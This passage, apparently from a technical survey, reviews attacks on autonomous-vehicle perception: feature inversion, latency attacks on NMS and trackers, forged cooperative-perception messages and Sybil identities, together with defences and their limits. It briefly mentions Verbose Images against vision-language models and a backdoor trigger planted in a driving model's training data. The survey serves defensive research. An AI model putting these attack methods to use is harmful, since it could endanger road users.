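| Severe | 18 | 0.99 |
| Severe | 20 | 0.56 |
| Extreme | 20 | 0.47 |

Under the same noise, the detector was excellent at three of the splits and close to useless at the deepest one. At layer 20, the score under severe noise varied from 0.56 to 0.85 as the attack strength changed, with no steady trend, so the individual figures are somewhat uncertain. Each check took between 6.5 and 47 ms on a workstation graphics card, and checks took longest at early splits, where the blocks are largest. The slowest checks alone would exceed the 32 ms left for the network in the earlier *TURBO* example.

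Yousefi and Debroy justify their approach partly by the overhead of conventional security, but the methods they call burdensome are specialised ones that let a server compute on data it cannot read. Ordinary authentication adds far less overhead and would reject every block altered on the link, however subtle the change. Their noise model adds random values directly to the features, whereas ordinary data links check for damaged packets and discard or resend them. The detector is more useful against an attacker inside the car's software, who can alter features before the car computes the authentication tag. It could also help when a faulty sensor produces strange features.

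### Rebuilding the picture from features

An intermediary who only reads the features can still do harm by reconstructing the camera image from them, an attack called feature inversion. Designers have often treated split models as a way to protect privacy because the image itself never leaves the vehicle.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, showed how weak that protection can be. Their attacker doesn't know the model's parameters but can feed it pictures and collect the resulting features. An attacker who owns a car with the same software might be able to do this. The method has three stages:

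1. One network learns to convert features into the compact code of an existing image autoencoder.
2. A second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion, corrects the code so that it resembles that of a natural photograph.
3. The autoencoder's decoder turns the corrected code into a picture.

Training took 4,096 pairs of images and features. The attacker could then reconstruct a new picture in a single pass, without a separate search for each image. Ren and colleagues checked whether a classifier labeled the reconstruction correctly and whether a vision-language model named the same main object in it as in the original.

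| Model and split | Correct label | Same main object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first block | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, second block | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50, third block | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50, fourth block | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| YOLO11n, a small object detector | 23.6% | 23.9% |

Moving the split from the first block to the third barely protected the image. Splitting at the fourth block protected it better, but that is the last block, so little work remains for the server. On a separate set of everyday scenes not used in training, an object detector's results on the originals and the copies agreed for 69% of objects, or 59% under a stricter matching rule.

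Such a copy can reveal that a pedestrian stood at a particular crossing. It is weaker evidence of who the person was, because an image generator can fill gaps with plausible detail that was never in the scene. The risk of invented detail is greatest with deep splits, where the features hold less of the original picture.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Breakable Is Privacy*, tried to explain what makes features reversible. They start from a known limit on guessing:

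P ≥ (H − 1) / log₂N.

P is the chance that the attacker picks the wrong image, H is the attacker's remaining uncertainty in bits after seeing the features, and N is the number of possible images. With 1,024 possible images and 6 bits of remaining uncertainty, the attacker is wrong at least (6 − 1)/10 = 50% of the time. Good protection therefore requires sending features that keep H high but still produce the right answer.

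Their defence, SiftFunnel, makes the car's part of the model send fewer channels and trains it to remove information about the image that the task doesn't need. They measured how closely a reconstruction matched the original on a scale where 1 means identical. For small photographs of faces, SiftFunnel lowered the match from 0.99 to 0.69, while the model's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.4%. An attacker who knew part of the new design and adapted to it raised the match to 0.83. Adding random noise gave a worse trade-off. In a test on everyday objects, it lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points and left the match at 0.93. Ren and colleagues also found that two earlier defences only lowered their 71.3% to 62.2% and 59.0%.

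Encryption protects privacy against outsiders on the link better than any of these defences, because it keeps them from obtaining the features. Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't help once the features are exposed, for instance on a compromised server. The server has to decrypt the features to process them, so its operator could reconstruct pictures of pedestrians, homes and number plates, and so could an intruder who copied stored features. Operators who keep features should therefore apply the same access restrictions and deletion rules to them as to camera images.

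Fully homomorphic encryption would hide the features from the server too, because it allows calculation on encrypted data. Li, Zhang and Au (2026), in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, ran most of an image classifier this way. Their method was about 13 times faster than doing all the work in the cloud, but each picture still took 1,033 seconds, nearly 7,000 times *TURBO*'s deadline. It also assumes that the server performs the calculation correctly, so it would protect the privacy of people in the picture but wouldn't guarantee that the car gets the right answer.

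## Attacks that make the answer late

Encryption and authentication protect a message's contents but don't ensure that it arrives on time. A latency attack tries to delay a correct answer until it is no longer useful. In the formula for the total wait, an attacker on the network increases the round-trip time or reduces the bandwidth, and an attacker who supplies images or features that are slow to process increases the execution time. An attacker needs a radio transmitter, a lot of traffic or control of a point on the route to slow the network, but can slow the computation with a single input of ordinary size that needs far more processing than usual.

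### Delay in the network

Congestion occurs when data reaches a link faster than the link can send it on. The excess waits in a queue, and once the queue is full, the equipment discards new packets (the small blocks of data that networks carry). If 1 megabyte is waiting ahead of a car's frame on a 10 Mbps link, the frame waits 0.8 seconds. An attacker can cause congestion by flooding the server's internet connection with traffic from many machines, or by running heavy uploads through the base station that serves the car. In the earlier example with a 68 ms round trip, every answer would be late once the car's share of the uplink fell below 0.85 Mbps.

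A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the car or the base station uses to receive. The attacker needs no keys or passwords, but has to be close enough for the noise to interfere with the real signal. Weak jamming slows a mobile connection rather than breaking it, because phones and base stations respond to a poor signal by switching to a slower, more robust encoding and resending damaged blocks.

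Whether a lost packet delays the answer also depends on the protocol. TCP, which carries much of the traffic on the internet, delivers data complete and in order:

1. The sender numbers the data, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived.
2. If the acknowledgements reveal a gap, or stop coming before a timer runs out, the sender resends the missing data.
3. The receiving computer holds back everything after the gap until the missing data arrives.

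An attacker who discards 1% of packets at random can delay far more than 1% of video frames. A 33.3 KB frame fills about 23 packets, so the chance that it loses at least one is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. A prompt resend adds about one round trip, which was 68 ms at the median in San Francisco. If the resent packet is also lost, the sender may have to wait for the retransmission timer, which commonly runs for at least 200 ms and doubles after each further failure. Later frames are held up too, even if they have already reached the server. TCP also sends more slowly after a loss, because loss usually means congestion.

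UDP, a simpler protocol, doesn't resend anything. The server can skip an incomplete frame and process the next one, which comes 33 ms later at 30 frames a second. This suits driving, where a new frame is usually worth more than an old one. However, compressed video mostly stores changes from earlier frames, so one loss can spoil the picture until the next frame that is stored in full. UDP also doesn't help when congestion or jamming has reduced the bandwidth.

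Cutting the connection may do less harm than slowing it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *CP-FREEZER* that when messages from other vehicles are jammed, a car goes back to its own sensors, which shortens its view but leaves its perception working. A car with local fallback likewise keeps its own detections, and in the 2023 design it should soon stop sending frames and waiting for answers if the connection is completely blocked. An attacker who holds replies until just after the deadline could make the car wait on every frame, for 198 ms each time in the earlier example.

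### Delay in the computation

The step in which many detectors remove duplicate boxes is called non-maximum suppression (NMS). It usually works as follows:

1. The software discards boxes with low confidence and sorts the rest from highest to lowest.
2. It keeps the first box and compares it with every other box on the list.
3. It deletes the boxes that overlap the kept one too much. The measure of overlap is the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.
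4. It repeats the comparison with the next remaining box until it reaches the end of the list.

If no boxes overlap, the software compares every pair. For n boxes that takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. Overlapping boxes need far fewer comparisons. If 100 boxes surround one pedestrian, the first round makes 99 comparisons and deletes 99 boxes. The attacker therefore needs many small boxes that are spread out.

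The attacker uses the same gradient methods as in the hiding attacks but aims to lift as many candidate boxes as possible above the confidence threshold. The Phantom Sponges attack did this with one universal perturbation while preserving the real detections. *Overload* (2023) studied the effect on small on-board computers. Its attack made image processing take up to ten times as long, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026).

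The total delay grows much less than the number of comparisons. If a stage normally takes a share f of the processing time and an attack makes that stage A times slower, the survey gives

total slowdown = 1 + f(A − 1).

For example, an attack called Groundswell increased the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000. In the worst case, NMS would then make about 36,000 times as many comparisons, but the time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. The attack also hid 82% of the objects the detector had originally found, which would probably endanger a car more than the extra 26 ms. Still, the delay would use most of the 32 ms left for the network in the earlier *TURBO* example.

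### False boxes in the tracker

After detection, a tracker links the boxes in each frame to objects from earlier frames. It typically compares every box with every existing track, so 20 boxes and 20 tracks make 400 pairs. It also keeps a track for some time after the object disappears, in case the object is only briefly hidden. False boxes can therefore add work long after they disappear.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first latency attack built around this memory. It divides the image into regions and makes false boxes appear in one region for just enough frames to start new tracks, then moves to the next. Before the tracker deletes the old tracks, the attack returns to each region and briefly revives them. If the detector reports at most 300 boxes per frame and the tracker remembers lost objects for 30 frames, the tracker could in theory hold 9,000 tracks. The attacker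 must be able to alter the camera images and must know the detector's parameters, but does not need to know the details of the tracker.

The survey reports that SlowTrack made tracking 454 times slower on average and the whole camera pipeline 28 times slower. By the formula above, tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's running time. In a later test on an on-board computer, the pool grew from about 20 tracks to 1,678, and tracking time rose from 3 to 140 ms.

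Ma and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in two simulated scenarios. They report a crash rate of about 95% in their abstract but 70% in their introduction, and both sections give about 30% for earlier attacks. Delay may not have caused all of these crashes. In the later test, the tracker's accuracy score fell from 57 to 1, so the software produced wrong tracks as well as late ones.

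An attacker can also create false objects without access to the image data. Muller, Song and colleagues did this by projecting light into the scene. Their attack, DetStorm, caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds, according to the survey.

### Slowing another car through shared features

CP-FREEZER attacks a car through cooperative perception. In the systems it targets, each vehicle converts its lidar data into intermediate features and sends them to its neighbours, which combine them with their own features before detecting objects. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one of these vehicles and has white-box knowledge of the victim's model. Message authentication would not stop the attack, because the attacker's vehicle is a genuine member of the network.

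The attacker adds a perturbation to the outgoing features. The optimisation raises the confidence scores of as many boxes as possible to the threshold, and stops raising each score once it passes. It also keeps the boxes less than about 5 metres long and at a plausible height, which helps them survive non-maximum suppression (NMS) and simple checks. The victim's latest features have not yet reached the attacker, so the attack uses the previous frame's features, shifted to allow for the vehicles' movement.

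The table shows the average time per frame for four cooperative perception algorithms. The RTX 2080 Super is the graphics card in the team's test vehicle, and the RTX 4090 is a much faster one.

| Algorithm | Normal, 2080 Super | Attacked, 2080 Super | Attacked, 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAlign | 0.05 s | 4.08 s | 1.73 s |
| AttFusion | 0.04 s | 2.98 s | 1.29 s |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s | 2.25 s | 1.04 s |
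| V2VAM | 0.04 s | 1.01 s | 0.48 s |

The paper's headline result, a delay of over 3 seconds per frame and more than 90 times the normal delay, comes from CoAlign, the system that the attack slowed most. The team ran the test on the vehicle's own computer but loaded a simulated data set onto it instead of using live radio messages.

Much of the delay may come from the public research code, which is probably slow at NMS. Its default settings let at most 1,000 boxes into this step, or 499,500 pairs, which a graphics processor should be able to compare in a small fraction of a second. A production version might be slowed far less. Lowering the limit below 1,000 helped only partly, and slowdowns of up to 20 times remained.

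Two defences failed. Retraining on attacked data left most of the models unable to detect anything, and the one that still worked remained vulnerable. ROBOSAC, a method for identifying dishonest participants, restored much of the accuracy but lengthened the delay, because it runs the perception software repeatedly on different groups of vehicles and each run was already slow. For AttFusion on the faster card, the added delay rose from 81 to 778 times the normal time.

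### Testing the attacks under realistic settings

Many of these figures depend on settings that a real system might not use. In the survey *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis, Chen and Petit built a testing framework, EVADE, to find out how much of the effect remains under other settings. Monteuuis and Petit had also worked on CP-FREEZER. The survey describes tests of four published NMS attacks on 15 YOLO models, with seven hardware platforms, three export formats (the file formats used to deploy a model), three data sets and three defences.

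The attacks still worked after the model was exported to a different format, and Overload also worked when the model stored its parameters as 8-bit numbers. None of them worked on a different YOLO version or size. The two universal patterns failed on a different data set, even when both sets contained driving images. An attacker would therefore need to know exactly which model the car or server uses, and something about the scenes where it operates.

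The hardware results are also unfavourable to attackers. YOLOv5 can pass at most 25,000 boxes to NMS, or about 312 million pairs, and YOLOv8 can pass 8,000, or about 32 million pairs. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5's box limit allowed delays of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's kept them below half a second. On a graphics processor, no attack could supply enough boxes to exceed time limits of 100 to 500 ms. The paper concludes that NMS attacks in their current form are "just fantasy".

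That conclusion is convincing for the four attacks but does not cover every latency attack. The team timed NMS with artificial numbers of boxes and calculated whether an attack could exceed the limits, instead of timing every attack on every device. The limits are also generous compared with the 32 ms left for the remote detector in the *TURBO* example. EVADE did not test SlowTrack or CP-FREEZER, and excluded DetStorm because its code was not public.

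### Detectors without the suppression step

Some newer detectors don't need NMS because they are trained to report each object once. They evaluate a fixed number of possible detections in every frame, so false boxes cannot slow them down. The DETR models in the 2023 offloading experiments work this way, while the EfficientDet models in *TURBO* normally use NMS.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) showed in *TrackFlood* that the tracker behind such a detector is still vulnerable. Their attack optimizes for many false detections that are far apart, so that each is likely to start its own track. It assumes the attacker has white-box knowledge of the detector and can alter pixels between the camera and the model, for example through a hacked camera driver. For each detector, the team trained one universal perturbation on recorded driving images and applied it to 593 new frames.

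All timings are from an on-board computer that ran the detector on its GPU and the tracker on its CPU. The detector's running time changed by no more than 1%. The table shows how many times longer detection and tracking took together, for perturbation budgets of 8 and 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. The last column gives the share of frames that missed a 33 ms deadline at the larger budget.

| Detector | Tracker | Budget 8 | Budget 32 | Missed deadlines |
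|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 2.19 | 78% |

At the smaller budget, none of these combinations missed a deadline. The larger budget allows each colour value to change by up to an eighth of its full range, which a person would probably notice. Many of the false objects were things like chairs, umbrellas and a dining table, so driving software that discards irrelevant classes before tracking would remove part of the load. TrackFlood shows that removing NMS leaves the tracker vulnerable, but it is weak evidence that a subtle attack could make a car miss its deadlines.

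### Box limits and training

A limit on the number of boxes protects only the steps that come after it. In a popular software package for YOLO models, the limit on final detections applies after NMS. When it was lowered from 300 to 10 in the EVADE experiments, the attacked detector output 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. This reduces the tracker's work but not the number of comparisons in NMS, whereas a limit placed before NMS reduces both. A limit of 10 would also remove real people and vehicles from the detector's output on a busy street.

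The TrackFlood team tested a defence that limits how many boxes pass from the detector to the tracker, and it has the same trade-off. For RT-DETR, a limit of ten boxes almost eliminated the slowdown at the smaller budget, but admitted only 42% of the detections in unaltered images. For YOLO26, the same limit kept 95% of the detections and reduced the slowdown from 17% to 10%. An attacker who knew the limit might also give false boxes higher confidence than real ones, so that the real ones would be dropped first.

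TrackShield instead limits the work inside the tracker and removes tracks that look false. The survey reports that TrackShield cut tracking time under the SlowTrack attack from 140 ms to 6 ms, and the share of frames missing a 50 ms deadline from 100% to 0.7%. It did not restore the tracker's accuracy, so the car would receive results on time, but they would still be poor.

Training can reduce the number of false boxes before they reach any limit. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) adapts adversarial training to do this, taking into account how many boxes the hardware can process in time. Under attack, its detector ran at 43 frames a second on an on-board computer, up from 13 without the defence. Retraining gave much worse results in CP-FREEZER, but it was limited to five passes through the data and used a different kind of model.

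Image filters may also help. In the EVADE tests, a diffusion-based filter returned the number of boxes to normal, and JPEG compression removed most of the false boxes from one model but was less reliable on others. None of the attackers had adapted to the filters.

### Queues at a shared server

When many cars share a server, one sender's costly inputs can delay everyone else's answers. The effect grows sharply as the server approaches full capacity. If requests arrive at random and processing times vary randomly, the average wait in the queue is

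wait = ρ / (μ(1 − ρ)),

where μ is the number of requests the server can process per second and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. A server that processes 36.5 requests a second has an average wait of 47 ms at 63% of capacity, 364 ms at 93%, and 2.7 seconds at 99%.

An attacker can push a server towards that limit without sending extra requests. Some systems run a small model on the device and ask the server only when the small model is unsure. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) altered images to narrow the gap between the small model's two most likely answers, so that the device sent the images to the server. With white-box access and a budget of 8, they raised the share of images sent from 46.3% to 99.9%. An attacker who could observe only whether the device had used the server reached 88.5%, with at most 31 observations per image.

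They then simulated a server that received images from 50 senders, each producing one image per second. Normally the senders offloaded about 23 images a second, or 63% of the server's capacity. When half of the senders used altered images, the load reached 100%. The slowest 1% of honest requests then took more than 1,737 ms, up from 166 ms. This tenfold increase depends on how busy the server already was and on when requests arrived. With other arrival patterns, the delay grew by a factor of about 2 to 13.

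The GateDrain team tested the attack only on a standard dataset of small everyday images, not driving scenes, and simulated the queue without network delays. DeepSloth, an earlier attack that the survey describes, forced at least 96% of images to the cloud part of a split model, but it was also tested on everyday images. *TURBO* would not be vulnerable in the same way, because it chooses remote models by available bandwidth and accuracy measured in advance. In the 2023 system, the developer writes the rule for sending a frame, so the system would have this weakness if the rule relied on the on-board model's confidence.

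An attacker can also occupy a server by making a model that answers in words write longer answers, because each additional word takes more computing time. According to the survey, an attack called Verbose Images used altered pictures to make four vision-language models write about eight times as much on average, and the delay rose between 2 and 24 times depending on the model. Another attack hid a trigger in a driving model's training data, so that images containing a certain reflection produced very long answers. A strict limit on answer length bounds the delay but may cut off an answer before it reaches the driving decision.

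GateDrain's defence limits each sender's requests, reserves some capacity for authenticated users and serves them first. This kept the slowest authenticated requests below 80 ms, even when the attacker spread the load over 250 false identities. Protecting honest users who weren't authenticated required a limit on all unauthenticated traffic, which also rejected 52% of those users' requests.

A fleet operator can keep out false identities by requiring every car to authenticate. But the study did not consider attackers with valid accounts, and prioritizing authenticated users would not help if altered images came from the operator's own cars. Limiting the number of requests from each car would reduce the damage from attacks like GateDrain. To contain attacks that make each request take longer to process, the operator would also have to limit each car's server time, because an image with thousands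 of false boxes still counts as one request.

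## False data from other vehicles and roadside units

An attacker who controls a genuine vehicle can use its valid credentials to send false information to cars that rely on cooperative perception. CP-FREEZER used such information to slow the receiving car's computer. False data can also make a car brake for a person who isn't there or fail to detect a real person.

### Three ways to share

In early fusion, vehicles send one another raw sensor data, usually lidar points, and each receiver runs its detector on the combined points. In intermediate fusion, the type that CP-FREEZER attacks, they send features. In late fusion, they send lists of detected objects. Raw data keeps the most detail but needs the most bandwidth.

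The published standards for sharing objects use late fusion. In Europe, a Collective Perception Message lists the objects the sender's sensors have detected (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, 2026). A separate Cooperative Awareness Message gives the sender's own position, speed and heading. SAE International, a standards body, defines similar messages for North America. Most of the attack research concerns intermediate fusion instead.

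Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second approaches a parked bus, and an attacker's car is coming the other way. With late fusion, a false pedestrian could make the first car brake as follows:

1. The attacker's software adds a pedestrian to its list, just in front of the bus, and signs the message.
2. The receiving car confirms that the signature is valid and converts the position to its own coordinates.
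3. The bus hides the spot from the car's own sensors, so nothing contradicts the report, and the car adds the pedestrian to its list.
4. Further messages move the pedestrian towards the road, and the prediction module extends this path into the car's lane.
5. The planner brakes. To stop within 12 metres, the car must slow at 10² / (2 × 12) ≈ 4.2 metres per second squared, which a driver following closely may not manage.

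With early fusion, the attacker would have to forge lidar points that look like a person, and with intermediate fusion, the attacker would have to forge features that the receiver's network detects as a person.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature, like an authentication tag, shows only that the sender had the right key. An attacker whose software has that key can fabricate a pedestrian and then sign the message reporting it, and the signature will be valid.

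Receivers check a key against its certificate, a statement signed by a central authority that the key belongs to an approved vehicle. If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a radio receiver could follow its movements. The authority therefore gives each car a set of certificates under different pseudonyms, and the car switches between them.

When the authority learns that a vehicle is sending false data, it can revoke the vehicle's certificates. It can publish a list of revoked certificates, but a car without the latest list will still accept those certificates. *CATS* (2025) describes an alternative in which pseudonyms work only while the car keeps receiving short activation codes, so the authority can stop sending codes to an offender. Both methods act only after someone has discovered the false data, so they cannot protect cars that have already braked in response to it.

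Pseudonyms also help one attacker pose as many vehicles, which is known as a Sybil attack. A car that holds several valid certificates can sign messages under each of them, which *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) calls pseudonym abuse. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), an attacker can also copy another vehicle's credentials or exploit delays in distributing revocations. The attacker can then simulate a traffic jam, which is one of the four Sybil attack variants in *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026), or make several vehicles appear to report the same nonexistent pedestrian.

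Roadside units, the fixed radio stations that communicate with passing cars, can help expose false identities. *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) describes a method in which these units give passing vehicles signed time stamps. False identities that share one car collect the same series of stamps, whereas separate cars collect different series. The method might wrongly flag vehicles in a convoy because they pass each unit at almost the same time.

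### Inventing and erasing objects

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Zhang, Jin and colleagues measured how often an attacker controlling one vehicle could change what another perceived. The attacker fully controls one participating car, including its copy of the detection model, but cannot alter messages from other participants. The team simulated 300 scenarios in which the attacker tried to make the victim detect a nonexistent vehicle and 300 in which it tried to hide a real one. Each scenario had three to five connected cars and a target within 30 metres of the victim.

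| Data shared | Success in inventing a vehicle | Success in erasing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An attempt to add a false vehicle counted as successful if the victim's detector placed a box that overlapped the chosen spot at all, so some of the false vehicles may have been well out of position.

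To forge raw data, the attacker calculates where the lidar's beams would have struck a false car and moves the measured points there. Erasing a real car is harder. The attacker cannot delete points that other cars measured, so it adds points in a shape that lowers the detector's confidence. To forge features, the attacker runs one step of PGD per lidar sweep. The calculation took 89 ms and a sweep lasts about 100 ms, so the attacker can prepare each forgery one sweep ahead.

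With late fusion, an attacker can invent an object just by adding an entry to the list of objects its car shares. Erasing an object almost never worked, because another car's accurate report kept it on the victim's list. But if only the attacker's car can see a pedestrian, the attacker can hide the pedestrian by leaving them off the list.

The team also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a mock town for testing vehicles, and ran the Apollo driving software on altered versions of the recordings. In one scenario, a false moving car appeared in 76% of frames as the victim turned right, and Apollo stopped to give way. In another, the attack hid an approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames while the victim pulled out of a parking space. By the time the victim detected the car, a collision was unavoidable in the emulation. Both attacks used raw data, and the feature attacks worked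 in even more frames. Because Apollo ran on recordings, no real car responded to a forged object.

### Smaller shifts and hidden places

Inventing or erasing a whole car creates a large inconsistency that a defence can detect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that instead shifts a real car's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame. The tracker's estimate gradually moves to the wrong position, and the prediction module carries the error forward, so a car in the next lane seems to be changing lanes. The attacker needs the detection model's parameters but not those of the victim's tracker or planner.

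They tested this in a closed loop in the CARLA simulator. On clear roads, the false lane change made the victim brake in 9 of 12 runs and cut its speed by 52% on average within a second. In ten other runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane and the attack made it appear farther to the side. This delayed braking in four of them, reducing the time left before a collision from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Forged features directly affected driving in these runs, but the runs were few and used public research software rather than a manufacturer's system.

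Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, put false data where the receiver cannot check it. Messages are most useful when they describe places the receiver cannot see, but those are also the places where it is least able to verify them, which they call a "verification asymmetry". *GCP* (2025) describes a related attack that uses the victim's shared features to find its blind areas.

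The newest version of Lin and colleagues' attack needs no access to the victim's model or its outputs. They prepared it using several other models, and it produces each forgery in under 56 ms. Two defences that check for agreement between vehicles accepted the forged messages nearly every time.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao object that errors in blind areas rarely affect driving because the false objects tend to be far away. In an example from an earlier version of the attack, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim. The objection is reasonable for open roads, but the space in front of a parked bus is hidden and close.

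### Effects on traffic

Gaber and colleagues simulated traffic in which some cars acted on false messages. Of the 1,870 vehicles, 374 sent attacks and 150 others adjusted their speed to the messages they received. There were 66 collisions in a run without attacks, 105 with false speed reports, and 76 with false identities and ghost vehicles. Some other groups of attacks produced fewer collisions than the attack-free run.

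These totals are weak evidence because each case ran only once, in the same traffic scenario. Only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car acting on an attacked message at the time. The simulation also switched off the normal safe-speed check while a car obeyed message-based commands, so a car that checked its own sensors might have avoided some of the crashes.

In one sequence, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The car behind accelerated in response and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second. In another, a car started moving because of a false acceleration report, then truthfully reported its own movement, which prompted a third car to start moving. Blocking the attacker's messages to the third car would not have helped, because that car was responding to an honest message. *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)* (Ukkusuri,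 Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) also reports that falsified safety messages affected whole queues of simulated vehicles.

### Comparing reports with sensors and free space

The simplest defence is to compare a report with the receiver's own sensor data. If the car can see the spot and finds it empty, it can reject the report of a pedestrian. It cannot check a report about the area behind the bus, because its sensors cannot see there. Rejecting every object it cannot confirm would protect it from false pedestrians but remove the main benefit of cooperative perception.

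Small changes are easy to miss even in plain view. A half-metre shift affects less than 0.04% of the feature map, so it is hard to detect by comparing whole maps. Zhang, Zhang and Mao built PoseGuard to compare only the features around objects that could affect the car's path. In simulated data, it detected 58–84% of half-metre attacks, with false alarms in 5% of clean cases. None of the earlier defences they tested detected more than about 13% of the attacks.

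PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification that the attacker uses to outweigh honest cars' features. In tests with shifts of up to two metres, it caught 9–15% of attacks without amplification. Unamplified attacks succeeded 42–68% of the time, compared with 75–94% for the full attack, so an attacker might accept the lower success rate to avoid detection.

Cars can also check for false data by comparing their views of free space. In the system that Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose, each car shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. A detected object in a free area suggests that an attacker invented it, and an occupied area without a detected object suggests that an attacker erased one. Each map is about 10 KB, and the whole check took 92 ms.

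According to the paper's headline result, this detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the detailed results for individual attacks range from 81% to 84%. Pedestrians cause more false alarms because they occupy little space. For invented pedestrians, the detection rate was about 78% and the false-alarm rate was 14.5%.

The check cannot detect a false object if no honest car can see the spot where it supposedly is. In the simulations, maps from honest cars covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres, but each scenario had several connected cars close together. Where few cars share data, the attacker's car may often be the only one with a view past the bus.

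### Agreement and reputation

Another group of defences looks for agreement among subsets of senders. ROBOSAC, for example, accepts a subset whose combined result agrees with the receiver's own view. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, argue that even the receiver's view may be false, for example if someone has fired laser pulses at its lidar. They use the previous trusted frame as the reference instead. For each new frame, they divide the vehicles into two groups, run detection for each group and calculate

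similarity = matches / (objects now + objects before − matches).

Honest results scored around 0.8 in tests, and attacked ones rarely exceeded 0.3. If k vehicles are dishonest, a random group contains none of them with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so if a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably log₂(1/0.25) = 2 attackers. The method treats vehicles that are rarely in a passing group as suspects. It needed about 2.5 checks per frame and restored detection precision to 79.4–86.9% of its level before the attack.

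The similarity score works best against attacks that disrupt much of the scene. If a frame contains 20 objects and the attacker adds one pedestrian, the similarity is 20 / (21 + 20 − 20) ≈ 0.95, which would pass easily. Comparing subsets also can't establish whether an object reported by only one sender is real. The pedestrian disappears when the receiver leaves out that sender's data, whether or not the sender is honest.

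Reputation systems use a sender's past reports. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes one that estimates how far to trust both the senders and the objects they report. A common formula is

trust = α / (α + β),

where α measures the evidence in a sender's favour and β the evidence against it. An attacker can use true reports to outweigh a false one. If 99 of a car's reports in each frame are correct and one describes a false pedestrian, its score is 99 / (99 + 1) = 0.99, and stays there however long the attack continues.

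Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, avoid this by keeping a separate score for each suspicious pairing of a sender and an object. The lowest of these scores limits the sender's overall trust. Each new piece of evidence has the weight

w = λ·|2q − 1|,

where q is the other senders' estimate of the chance that the object exists, and λ sets how strongly the evidence counts. If the others have good evidence that the spot is empty, q might be 0.1 and the weight 0.8λ. If nobody else can see the spot, q stays at 0.5 and the weight is zero. A false report about a place that only its sender can see therefore costs the sender no trust under this rule.

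Reputation systems also depend on recognising when messages come from the same sender, which pseudonyms are meant to prevent. *CATS* notes that one earlier system of shared trust scores did not support pseudonyms and offered only weak protection against false identities.

Checking consistency over time may help when only one sender can observe an area. Lin and colleagues' defence, STTrust, checks for objects that appear suddenly, jump or vanish, and combines this with the sender's record. It detected over 90% of their blind-area attacks. However, a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus also appears suddenly, and an attacker could give a false pedestrian a smooth path.

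None of these defences can detect a sender that sees a real pedestrian but falsely claims that it could not see that spot. Liu and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model because it withholds information rather than adding false information. The receiving car is no worse off than without cooperative perception, unless it drives past the bus faster because it expects a warning.

### Roadside units as witnesses and targets

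A roadside sensor can supply the missing second view if it is positioned to see past the bus. It could contradict a false report of a pedestrian or reveal a real pedestrian that a dishonest sender left out. The sensor needs to be independent of the sender, because their agreement proves little if both rely on the same compromised server.

Zhang, Mao and Feng (2026), in *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks*, used roadside sensing to look for signs of an attack in how cars drive. Their software predicts how a car should normally move and raises an alarm if the car's actual path differs too much. They tested it on recorded traffic at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with simulated attacks that delayed a car's camera processing or disrupted its communications.

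When the attack disrupted communications, the software gave the correct answer in 93% of cases while running live. It raised the alarm an average of 0.4 seconds before the danger became critical, enough time for a car at 10 metres per second to travel four metres. For the camera attack, it was right in 96% of cases and gave 1.4 seconds' warning. The team did not test forged objects. A car that brakes for a false pedestrian might also look abnormal, but the alarm would come only after the car had begun to react.

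The false-alarm rate in the communications test was 7%, or 2 of 28 normal cases. If the rate were the same in everyday use, the system would raise about 70 false alarms a day at a roundabout with 1,000 normal merges a day. An alarm could prompt a closer check, but it would be a poor reason to stop a car automatically.

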